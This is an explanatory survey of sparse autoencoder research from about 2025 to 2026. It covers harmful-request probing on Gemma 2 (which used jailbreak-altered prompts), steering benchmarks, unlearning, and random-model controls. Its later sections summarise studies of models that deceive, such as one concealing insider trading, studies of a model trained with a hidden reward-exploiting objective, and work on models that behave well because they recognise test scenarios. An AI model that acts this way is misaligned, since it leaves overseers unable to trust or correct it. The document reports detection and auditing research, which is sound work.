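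The remaining, more modest hope was that an imperfect picture of a model might still be good enough for important jobs, such as detecting whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. The researchers reasoned that if SAEs are eventually going to help with problems that hard, they should already make something new possible. So they looked for a task that had an objective score, that other people cared about, and that they could describe without mentioning interpretability. They planned to compare SAEs with well-built baselines on this task. Beating the baselines would be best, but coming close with a substantially different method would also count in favour of SAEs.

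The Google DeepMind team tested how well SAEs help recognise harmful requests in out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differ in kind from the training data. The team chose this task because it expected SAEs to have an advantage. It assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, each with its own latent or small group of latents. A sparse probe could then pick out those latents and ignore accidental clues.

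### The design

The model was Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of one of Google's open models, and the probes read its activations at layer 20. The label depended only on what the user was asking for. A harmful request was still labelled harmful if the model complied with it, so the probes could not succeed merely by predicting refusals.

| | Training and validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that sound toxic from an over-refusal benchmark, internal chat data |
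| Jailbreaks added to harmful requests | Four | Two others |
| Instructions that make a request harmless | Two | Two others |
| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

A jailbreak is wording meant to get around a model's refusals, and adding one can make a harmful request look less harmful. The other alterations made prompts look more harmful than they were, because they kept the alarming text but asked only for an operation on its wording, such as counting the words. A probe that merely reacted to alarming vocabulary would therefore make mistakes. Where the jailbreaks differed in strength, the researchers used the weaker ones for training to make the out-of-distribution (OOD) test harder.

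Taking each latent's highest value over the whole prompt worked slightly better than reading only the last token of the user's message. Anthropic's researchers had found a clearer benefit from using the maximum in their work on bioweapons. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma gathers the relevant information at the end of the message, which would leave less to gain from the other tokens. If so, the choice of pooling, which complicated the earlier comparisons, mattered less here.

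### Results

The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the previous section. A score of 0.999 means a probe puts one in 1,000 harmful–harmless pairs in the wrong order.

| Classifier | In distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe on the activation | 1.0 | About 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Clearly worse than the dense probe | Worse, though close in some cases after fine-tuning |
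| Sparse probe with 2 to 50 latents | Nearly perfect once k is large enough | Worse than the dense probe |
| Dense probe on the Gemma Scope reconstruction | 0.0018 below the dense probe | 0.048 below |
| Dense probe on the fine-tuned SAE's reconstruction | 0.0024 below | 0.039 below |

Single latents could not fit even the training data well, but sparse probes using more latents could. The post's summary says about 20 were needed, while its detailed results say the gap was largely closed with 5 or more. Choosing latents by difference in average activation gave similar results to choosing them with a regression that drives most weights to zero.

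The sparse probes' performance fell more than the dense probe's on data from a different distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Both kinds of probe classified new examples from the original distribution almost perfectly, so ordinary overfitting to a small sample does not explain the difference.

The probes in the last two rows of the table could use the whole reconstruction x̂, with no limit on the number of latents, which separates the effect of the dictionary from the effect of sparsity. They still did worse than a probe on the original activation x, so the SAE must have discarded something useful. The drop in performance was negligible in distribution, so a researcher who tested only on familiar data would have missed it.

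A difference of 0.048 looks small because AUROC is compressed near 1. If the dense probe scores 0.999, the probe on the reconstruction scores 0.951, and the share of wrongly ordered pairs rises from 1 in 1,000 to 49 in 1,000. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a formula for converting such scores into the distance between the two classes:

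d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here d′ is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, in standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The formula assumes that both classes' scores are normally distributed with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.999 then corresponds to a d′ of 4.4, and an AUROC of 0.951 to a d′ of 2.3. By this measure, the reconstruction loses nearly half of the separation between the classes.

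### Fine-tuning on chat data

The team first suspected that its own SAEs were unsuited to the task. Gemma Scope included some SAEs for the chat model, but they were trained on ordinary pretraining data formatted as user prompts. This data contained no answers written by the chat model, so the SAEs might have missed concepts specific to conversations.

Smith and colleagues therefore trained new SAEs only on chat data and fine-tuned existing ones on the same kind of data. The two approaches helped about equally, and they used fine-tuning from then on because it was quicker. Fine-tuning closed about half of the gap between SAE probes and dense probes. Reconstruction improved less, recovering 0.009 of the lost 0.048, or about a fifth.

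Several further changes made no clear difference to the probes. The team gave some latents new random weights before fine-tuning, in case all of them already represented other concepts, and added the prompts from the probing task to the fine-tuning data. Smith and colleagues were puzzled that so many variations performed alike, and thought the experiment might be too noisy to show differences between them. They could therefore have missed a training recipe that improves SAE probes slightly.

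This work also exposed a weakness in the automated interpretability score. The usual average gives every latent the same weight, however often it is active. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents, for example, 127,500 might each respond to one pair of adjacent tokens and score 1, while the other 3,500 score 0 but do nearly all the reconstruction. The average would be 0.97. If each latent in the first group is active on one token in 10,000 and each in the second on half of all tokens, weighting by frequency gives about 0.007, so almost none of the latents active on a typical token would be interpretable.

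The L0 penalty does not discourage such frequent latents, because it depends only on the average frequency. Two latents that are each active on 10% of tokens receive the same penalty as one active on 19% and one on 1%. The team added a term based on the square of each frequency. The squares sum to 0.020 for the first pair and 0.036 for the second, so the uneven pair now receives a larger penalty. This change removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. The researchers were not sure it was an improvement, since training may have split each frequent latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret.

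### How far to trust the dense probe

The dense probe's OOD score was near-perfect, so SAEs could not have scored noticeably higher even if they were more robust. A tie would still have counted in their favour. The dense probe's success surprised the team and suggested that developers could already use such probes to monitor models for unsafe behaviour with little compute.

Other researchers have found dense probes much less reliable on similar tasks. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used seven language models to train probes to separate Alpaca prompts from either of two sets of harmful prompts. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same sources, but a classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases did nearly as well. On harmful prompts from new sources, the probes' accuracy never rose above 44%, and in one case the probe recognised none.

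To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts with harmless content but keep the sentence structure. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these versions as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned to recognise a style of instruction.

Part of the difference from the Google DeepMind result comes from the choice of measure. Accuracy depends on the threshold above which a probe classifies a prompt as harmful, while AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one dataset and found that it caught only 19% to 34% in another. A probe can therefore have a high AUROC and still fail as a filter until someone recalibrates it.

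The threshold does not fully explain the later study's poor results, because its probes also ranked prompts poorly. On prompts from OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, the probes had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that saw only the text. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but were benign. Tsatsos trained the probes on 450 prompts, whereas Smith and colleagues used a cleaned dataset of more than 4,000, including harmless prompts that contained alarming text. These differences could explain much of the gap, but no one has tested them separately. The score of 0.999 is good evidence about probes trained on Smith and colleagues' carefully prepared dataset, but much weaker evidence about harmful-request probes in general.

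### The question-mark latent

SAEs helped the researchers clean the data. In an early version of the experiment, they ranked latents by how well these separated Alpaca from HarmBench, and one of the best appeared to respond to question marks. They then found that Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. A classifier could therefore score well by treating every question as harmless, without learning anything about harm. The latents also revealed other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and the team removed these before the final comparison.

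Cleaning the data also helped the dense probe. Smith and colleagues presume that the probe would otherwise have learned the same accidental clues and done worse on the OOD set. The final scores therefore understate the SAEs' contribution, because SAEs helped clean the data used to train the winning method. The size of this benefit is unknown.

The team was not sure it would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, unless it had read through the examples. It acknowledged that Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws with an ordinary probe. Because the flaw is in the data, researchers can look for it with an SAE from a different model than the one they want to monitor. For example, they could inspect a dataset with Gemma 2 and its public SAEs before training a probe on a larger model that has none.

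### Why the sparse probes might have lost

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations and guess that several of them apply at once.

Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. In that case, even a perfect SAE, whose latents exactly match the model's concepts, would give a poor sparse probe. It would be a basic problem for SAEs if they could not isolate the concepts that people most want to monitor. Alternatively, "harmful" may just be a fuzzy category that reflects the labellers' judgement, but then it is surprising that the dense probe generalised so well.

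The concepts may instead be simple but badly learned, for example because of feature absorption. Better training could fix this, so it would be a reason to keep improving SAEs.

The dictionary may also lack some of the necessary directions, in which case a sparse probe would have to approximate them with the available latents. This too would be a fault in current SAEs that better training might correct.

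The last possibility is that the SAE represents accidental clues just as well as real ones. A sparse probe would then be no more likely to use the real ones. Removing the misleading latents first might still make SAEs useful for probing, but the team had already done something similar by cleaning the data, which improved both kinds of probe.

A small example shows how missing directions and accidental clues could produce the observed pattern. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for a formatting clue and one for harmful intent. In training, harmful prompts give (1, 1) and harmless ones give (0, 0), so either coordinate predicts the label perfectly. In the new data, half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones contain the clue.

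| Classifier | Training AUROC | AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe with equal weights | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| One latent, for intent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One latent, for the clue | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A dense probe trained with a penalty on large weights will weight the coordinates equally. On new data, it ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one in three of the four possible combinations of clues and ties them in the fourth, for a score of 0.875. A one-latent probe uses one of two latents that fit the training data equally well, so its expected score is 0.75. If the dictionary has no latent for intent, the one-latent probe can only score 0.5. Sparsity therefore helps if the probe uses the right latent, but a dense probe is safer when the training data cannot show which latent is right.

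A dense probe did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activation. If the SAE had kept all the information and harmful intent were merely complicated, the probe should have done equally well on both, so missing or distorted directions are probably part of the explanation. The gain from fine-tuning also suggests that part of the gap came from how the team had trained its SAEs. Neither result rules out the other explanations for the rest of the gap.

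A commenter on the post suggested an explanation less damaging to SAEs, that the model may have its own concept that closely resembles harmful intent but differs slightly from the datasets' definition. A latent that captured the model's concept exactly would then be a worse classifier than a probe trained on the datasets' labels. The commenter suggested testing whether latents predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse. The experiment could not test this because the team deliberately ignored refusals in its labels.

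### The decision to deprioritise SAE research

The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". It no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. But it did not think that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them, and it planned to keep them as one tool among others.

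Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify the change. Other groups had also reported negative results when using SAEs to steer a model's behaviour or make it unlearn knowledge, and SAEs had known defects such as feature absorption. The few clear wins over baselines mostly involved unusual or contrived tasks, and the team thought convincing uses would be easier to find if SAEs were a major advance. Nanda stressed on X that he had changed his mind because of all this evidence together. Team members disagreed about how much weight to give the probing experiment.

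The researchers still wanted others to study what limits SAEs, and pointed to Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example of progress on a known defect. They discouraged further work aimed mainly at improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They said they might return to SAEs if someone made significant progress on the core problems.

### Was the method weak or the task easy?

Marks, who had taken part in the dispute over Bloom's dictionaries, agreed that the experiments were valuable but disagreed about what they showed. He expected that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. The post partly concedes this, saying that in hindsight its authors are more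 confused about whether even an optimal SAE should beat a dense probe on OOD data.

Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is one of the tasks people care about, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes work and SAEs don't. He would have been satisfied with a slightly lower score from the SAEs. A large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because no such concept exists or because the SAEs were bad.

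Marks also distinguished two lessons people can draw when a simple baseline performs well. One is that the task was easier than it seemed, so an SAE's earlier success on it is weaker evidence for SAEs. The other is that fewer tasks need interpretability of any kind. How much each lesson applies depends on the baseline. When researchers find a flaw in a dataset by reading the text on which a linear probe scores highest, they are arguably still doing interpretability, so the result favours another interpretability method over SAEs. When they use a linear probe only as a classifier, they learn nothing about how the model works, so Marks would almost always take a win for such a probe as a sign that the task did not need interpretability.

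By this reasoning, the dense probe's better performance on harmful requests is a reason to expect less of interpretability as a whole. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, said he had become less optimistic about the whole field but still thought SAEs were underperforming relative to the investment in them. Marks accepted, however, that faults such as poor reconstruction should count against SAEs specifically. The loss of 0.048 on reconstructions is therefore more direct evidence of a defect in the dictionaries than the sparse probes' weaker results are.

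Marks's argument is weaker against the team's practical case. A developer who needs to detect harmful requests has little reason to use an SAE if an ordinary probe works better, whatever the reason. Marks thought a fairer test would have a person read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. This could help when nobody can collect data that separate the intended clue from an accidental one. One respondent questioned how often that would happen in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

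### The team's later view

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concluded that the prediction that sparse SAE probes would generalise better "by and large seems to have been false". A footnote mentions a partial exception, in which SAEs seemed better for classifiers that detect personal data, though they did worse when all the data were in English. The team thought it had made significant tactical errors by judging progress on sparsity and reconstruction, and had learned far more from tests on concrete tasks. It now regarded SAEs as a powerful way to discover unexpected things in a model, but recommended building a labelled dataset for concepts that researchers can already name.

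The same team released a much larger set of SAEs that month. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that fundamental SAE research remained a low priority and presents the release as a tool for other researchers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) attributes the release to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models carry out complex, multi-step behaviour. The new suite uses two technical ideas from the March post. Every SAE for a pretrained Gemma 3 model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat version, and the training penalty discourages latents that are active too often.

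## Steering, unlearning and discovery, 2025 to 2026

Researchers also hoped to use SAEs to change a language model's activations, which probes only read. In steering, they add a direction to the activations while the model writes, to push its output towards a chosen concept. In unlearning, they try to make the model lose some body of knowledge while keeping its other abilities. SAEs seemed well suited to both because every latent has a decoder direction that can be added or subtracted. Smith and colleagues cited disappointing results on such tasks as one reason for giving SAE research a lower priority.

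### Steering on AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering in *AxBench* on concepts taken from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model and two in the 9-billion-parameter version. Every concept therefore had a latent that supposedly matched it, which helps SAEs if the descriptions are accurate and hurts them if they are not.

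Several of the methods change an activation x in the same way:

x′ = x + αw

The number α sets the strength. For an SAE, w is the decoder direction of one latent. For difference-in-means, w is the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 texts with each concept, and Gemma wrote the 72 without it, so this w may also include some of the difference between the two models' writing styles.

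The steered model then answered ten ordinary instructions at 14 steering strengths. A language model judge rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept (c), relating to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f). Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, but a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so a model that repeats "bridge bridge bridge" scores zero however clearly it expresses the concept. Answers to five of the instructions determined which strength to use, and answers to the other five determined the final score.

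The benchmark also measured how well most methods detect a concept in text, using AUROC. The table averages over the four layers.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
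| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting the model to include the concept scored more than five times as high as the SAEs. Difference-in-means also beat the SAEs, but sometimes only narrowly. At layer 31 of the larger model, it scored 0.158 to the SAEs' 0.140 and won on only 52% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win.

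Methods that detected concepts well did not always steer well. The linear probe was among the best detectors but was worse than the SAEs at steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick a better latent for each concept, detection improved greatly but steering did not. They partly attributed the SAEs' poor results to Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions, which tend to name single words and miss more abstract concepts.

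### Choosing latents by their effects

Four months later, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that much of the deficit came from choosing the wrong latents. People usually choose a latent by the text that activates it, but that text can be a poor guide to the effect of turning the latent up.

One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model responds to the word "primary". Steering with it had no visible effect at low strength, but at high strength the model wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a latent in layer 22 makes words for hair more likely, although those words don't activate it. At a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw" by describing a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

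To find latents of the second kind, Arad and colleagues first multiply a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. This gives the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. They then add the latent at high strength while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and look at the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens. If the token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

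(1 − r/V)p

and subtract the value without steering. The result is the output score. In practice it is almost the same as the probability. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a token at rank 100 with a probability of 0.005 gets 0.004995.

Latents with high output scores were mostly in the last third of the layers. Latents in the first half tended to have high input scores, meaning that their directions favoured the same tokens that activated them. Few latents scored high on both. When the researchers kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.9, steered text contained about twice as many of the favoured tokens. Part of that gain is expected, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens. The AxBench test is more independent because its judge checks for the described concept.

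| Steering score, Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference-in-means, as first reported | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, as first reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as first reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as first reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

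The filtered latents roughly tripled the SAEs' published score and came close to methods that train on labelled text. But a good part of the gain came from rerunning the evaluation, before any filtering. The rerun accounted for 0.247 of the 0.330 gain at layer 31 (75%), and for 29% of the gain at layer 20. Arad and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because they had drawn different instructions, or because scores from a model judge are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They copied the other methods' scores from the original paper, so nobody knows how much those would have risen under the same conditions.

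The filter also changes which concepts count. Suppose ten latents, one per concept, have steering scores of 0.8 for four concepts and 0.1 for the other six. The average is 0.38, and dropping the six weak latents raises it to 0.8 although no latent steers any better. The other methods had to handle every concept. If the filter drops the latent for a concept someone wants, it helps them only if another latent for that concept passes. The result therefore supports the claim that many latents are unsuitable for steering, but it is weaker evidence that SAEs can match trained methods on a fixed list of concepts. Prompting remained about twice as good in either case.

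### A second reply, with better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blamed the descriptions instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that matched the tags. They predicted that a post had a given tag if the latent was active on more than a threshold share of the post's tokens. Their matching score heavily penalised latents that were active on posts without the tag. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, removed latents with very low output scores, and took the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

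Steering the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with latents from several of the forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the gap mostly closed on the rating for containing the concept. The comparison with LoRA is loose because the LoRA scores come from AxBench's concepts, and the new concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, using 20 instructions instead of ten.

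In their most interesting result, leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so latents chosen almost entirely by what activates them could steer well. This is in tension with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that the text that activates a latent is a poor guide to how well it steers. One possible explanation is that a latent active across much of a post about baseball responds to the topic, while the "primary" latent responds to a word, and a topic is more likely than a word to carry over into the text that follows. Neither study tested this.

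Both replies steer with one latent at a time, and adding more does not reliably improve steering. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), none of the selection methods tested improved steadily as more top-ranked latents were added. Past some point, latents with little or harmful effect outweighed the useful ones.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

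Researchers hoped that SAE latents people can understand would also be useful for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this by training 90 SAEs on three language models, with five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an automated interpretability score from SAEBench and a steering score from the AxBench procedure, based on 100 of its latents.

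They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is based on how often the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steers better. τ is 1 if this holds for every pair and 0 if it holds for half of them. The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Sparsity seems to account for some of this. Among SAEs with about the same L0, the average τ fell to 0.165, and its interval included zero. The association was strongest at the lowest L0, about 50, where τ was 0.54. At an L0 of about 520, τ was −0.22, which could be due to chance. Jørgensen and Hansen compared Gemma Scope SAEs with low and high L0 and found little difference in steering, so the fairly high L0 of the SAEs used in AxBench may not explain their weak results.

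Wang and colleagues also proposed choosing latents by amplifying each one and measuring how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changes, regardless of what the latent is supposed to mean. Across the three models, this improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over selection by output score. Among the latents chosen this way, the link between interpretability and steering performance disappeared and sometimes turned negative. Automated interpretability scores are thus a weak guide to which SAE to steer with, and of no evident use when latents are selected this way. The finding applies only to automated scores, and weaknesses in those scores may hide a stronger link.

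### Steering the language of the answer

AxBench covers only English. *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language. The benchmark has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, and every question can be paired with any target language. The score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, for answering in the right language and for staying relevant to the question.

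On Llama 3.1 8B, difference-in-means on raw activations scored 84.5 on average, compared with 67.7 for prompting and 42.3 for difference-in-means on SAE latents. Prompting did surprisingly badly when the target language was English, because the model often replied in the language of the question despite the instruction. This ranking reverses the AxBench result, where prompting scored far above difference-in-means.

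The two versions of difference-in-means are more closely related than their scores suggest. The SAE version averages the latents over text in the target language and over text in the source language, takes the difference, and decodes it. It also adds back whatever part of the activation the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Because decoding is linear, the two directions differ by a single term:

x̄ₜ − x̄ₛ = D(z̄ₜ − z̄ₛ) + (ēₜ − ēₛ)

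The subscripts t and s mark the target and source languages, a bar means an average, and e is the reconstruction error. The left side is the raw direction, and the first term on the right is the SAE's direction. At the same layer, the SAE's direction is therefore worse only if its errors differ systematically between languages. This could well happen if its training data contained little text in some of them, which *CLaS-Bench* suggests as a cause. The scores partly fit this explanation. The SAE version reached 85.4 for Chinese but only 10.0 for Japanese and 11.3 for Vietnamese, where the raw version scored 84.6 and 96.9. But the SAE version also scored 51.2 for English, against 95.9 for the raw version, and English is presumably the language an SAE's training data cover best.

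The benchmark compared the two versions at different layers. Public SAEs existed for only five of the model's layers, whereas the raw version could use any layer. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, the selected settings were layer 20 for raw activations and layer 25 for the SAE, so the 42.2-point gap is between two whole pipelines and cannot be attributed to the SAE alone.

The same nominal steering strength can also change the activation by different amounts. Both versions scale their difference to a fixed length, but the SAE version does so before decoding. If two latents contribute equally, a difference of length 1 becomes √2 after decoding when their decoder directions are the same, and 0 when they are opposite. The strength used is also unclear, since the survey lists 5 for the SAE and the benchmark's own discussion lists 15 as the best value. A fair test would compare both versions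 at one layer and match the length of the decoded change. Other work cited in the benchmark reports up to 90% success at switching languages with a single SAE latent, which is a further reason not to read 42.3 as a limit on what SAEs can do.

### Removing knowledge and detecting deception

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried to make two small Gemma models forget hazardous biology. They intervened on biology-related latents while the models answered multiple-choice questions. Setting a latent to zero was ineffective, so they had to set it to negative values. Intervening on a single latent could make a model forget the answers to some questions with few side effects. When they combined latents to cover several topics, the side effects were at least as large as those of RMU, an existing method that retrains part of the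 model.

Some later methods first classify the input and intervene only when it concerns the forbidden topic, while others use SAE latents to guide a permanent change to the model's weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that these results are hard to compare, because an intervention that depends on a separate controller stops working when someone removes it, whereas a change to the weights has no controller to remove.

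In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B. They then tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading. Ordinary linear probes reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. Probes on SAE latents did less well, which agrees with the results on sparse probing and harmful requests.

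### The case for discovery

In all these tests the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that this explains most of the disappointing results. If someone can name a concept, they can usually collect examples of it, and a method trained on those examples will tend to beat one trained without them. An SAE needs no labels and produces thousands of candidate concepts, so it should be most useful to people who don't yet know what to look for. As a small example, researchers used latents to find flaws in their datasets.

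The argument is plausible, but Peng and colleagues made it after the negative results had come in, and discovery is harder to score than classification. Without a list of what there was to find, readers can't tell how much a method missed, and a few striking discoveries can make it look good. Discovery methods therefore also need to be compared with baselines.

#### Hypotheses about text

Several of the same researchers had already built a system for discovery, described in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). Movva, Peng and colleagues start with texts and an outcome, such as headlines and how many people clicked on them. They train an SAE on text embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts) and select the latents that best predict the outcome. A language model then describes each selected latent, and the description becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines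 with a certain property get more clicks.

Researchers can test the method by checking these hypotheses on new data. It recovered the planted hypotheses in synthetic data better than the alternatives did, and it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings on real data. It also needed far less computation than recent methods in which a language model proposes the hypotheses directly. These results are some of the best evidence that SAEs are useful. They don't show whether latents match a language model's own features, because the method analyzes the collection of texts rather than the model.

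#### The auditing game

In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the reward models that developers use to rate answers. Four teams who had not been told the goal tried to discover it. Three succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth failed, but it could only send the model prompts and had no access to its weights or training data.

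The game shows that SAEs can help people find something they were not told to look for, but the SAEs may not have been necessary. Semantic search, which finds training passages similar in meaning to a query, also did well. The researchers had taught the model about the reward models' errors partly through documents written for the purpose, so the training data contained unusually direct clues. An SAE would have a clearer advantage if the data were unavailable or lacked such clues, but auditors would then find it harder to confirm what a latent means.

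#### Use by AI developers

Developers have used SAEs for this kind of exploration. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied why a model fine-tuned on bad advice in one narrow area starts to misbehave in others. They compared SAE latents before and after fine-tuning and found several that seemed to represent misaligned characters. One latent, which they called a toxic persona, controlled the misbehaviour most strongly and helped predict which models would show it. The researchers used the SAE to find a possible explanation, which they could then test by steering.

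Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes a similar comparison across training. The company used SAE latents and other methods to study whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised artificial test scenarios. Representations related to this recognition grew stronger during training, and suppressing some of them made misaligned behaviour more common in certain tests. This effect would have been harder to estimate from the model's answers alone.

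By December 2025, Google DeepMind, too, had come to see SAEs mainly as a tool for exploration. Lamsiyah and colleagues give similar advice in October 2026. They recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. To control a model's output, they suggest trying directions in the raw activations before using a dictionary. They find an SAE more compelling when people can reuse its latents across many questions, or when it demonstrably needs fewer resources or acts more precisely than the alternatives.

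## Comparisons with random dictionaries and untrained models, 2025 to 2026

An SAE is useful for exploring a model only if its latents reflect something the model has learned. Researchers usually cite good scores for reconstruction, automated interpretability and sparse probing as evidence that they do. Starting in January 2025, two groups tested this evidence by computing the scores without some of the training. One group used an untrained language model, and the other left part of the SAE untrained. Many of the scores stayed high, though what this shows depends on what each group left untrained.

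### What a null control can show

A null control repeats a measurement where the thing to be discovered is absent. If the score stays high, a high score isn't enough to establish the discovery. For example, suppose 95% of dictionaries that capture a model's features score above some threshold, but so do 90% of those that don't. If a dictionary had a 50% chance of capturing the features before the test, a score above the threshold raises that chance only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

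A dictionary that only ties with its control may still have found something, since good and bad dictionaries can both pass an easy test. A tie is also evidence only against claims about whatever the control removed. An untrained language model has learned nothing about language, but its input is still language, so a latent that detects the word "small" can be perfectly accurate. In an SAE with random decoder directions, training can still adjust the encoder.

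Bricken and colleagues had already run a control of this kind in 2023, on a one-layer transformer with shuffled weights.

### SAEs on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the test on a much larger scale in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and of several altered versions of each. The versions differ in their weights and embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

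| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | As trained | As trained |
| Randomised throughout | Random | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Randomised except embeddings | As trained | Random, as above |
| Before training | Pythia's published starting values | Pythia's published starting values |
| Noise control | New random noise each time a token occurs | As trained |

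In the noise control, a word has a different vector every time it appears, so no latent can respond to it consistently. Automated interpretability scores should therefore be no better than chance, and they were close to it. This shows the scoring method can give low scores when there is nothing to describe.

The randomised models did far better than the noise control. On the largest model, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents per SAE, and the fuzzing results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The randomised versions' explained variance was also much closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's. At 70 million parameters, the randomised versions had relatively low interpretability scores, but the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed as models grew. Loss recovered could not be used for comparison, because a randomised model predicts text so badly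 that replacing its activations makes little difference to its loss.

In a separate check on the 1-billion-parameter model, the interpretability score depended little on the quality of the dictionary. SAEs with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time were clearly worse on explained variance and loss recovered than the standard SAEs, which had 64 latents per dimension, but their interpretability scores were similar.

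#### Single words and broader concepts

One measure did separate trained from randomised models. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the text on which it was most active and calculated how its activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is token i's share of the latent's total activation in those examples. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy H of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, so latents in later layers tended to respond to more varied tokens. In randomised models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

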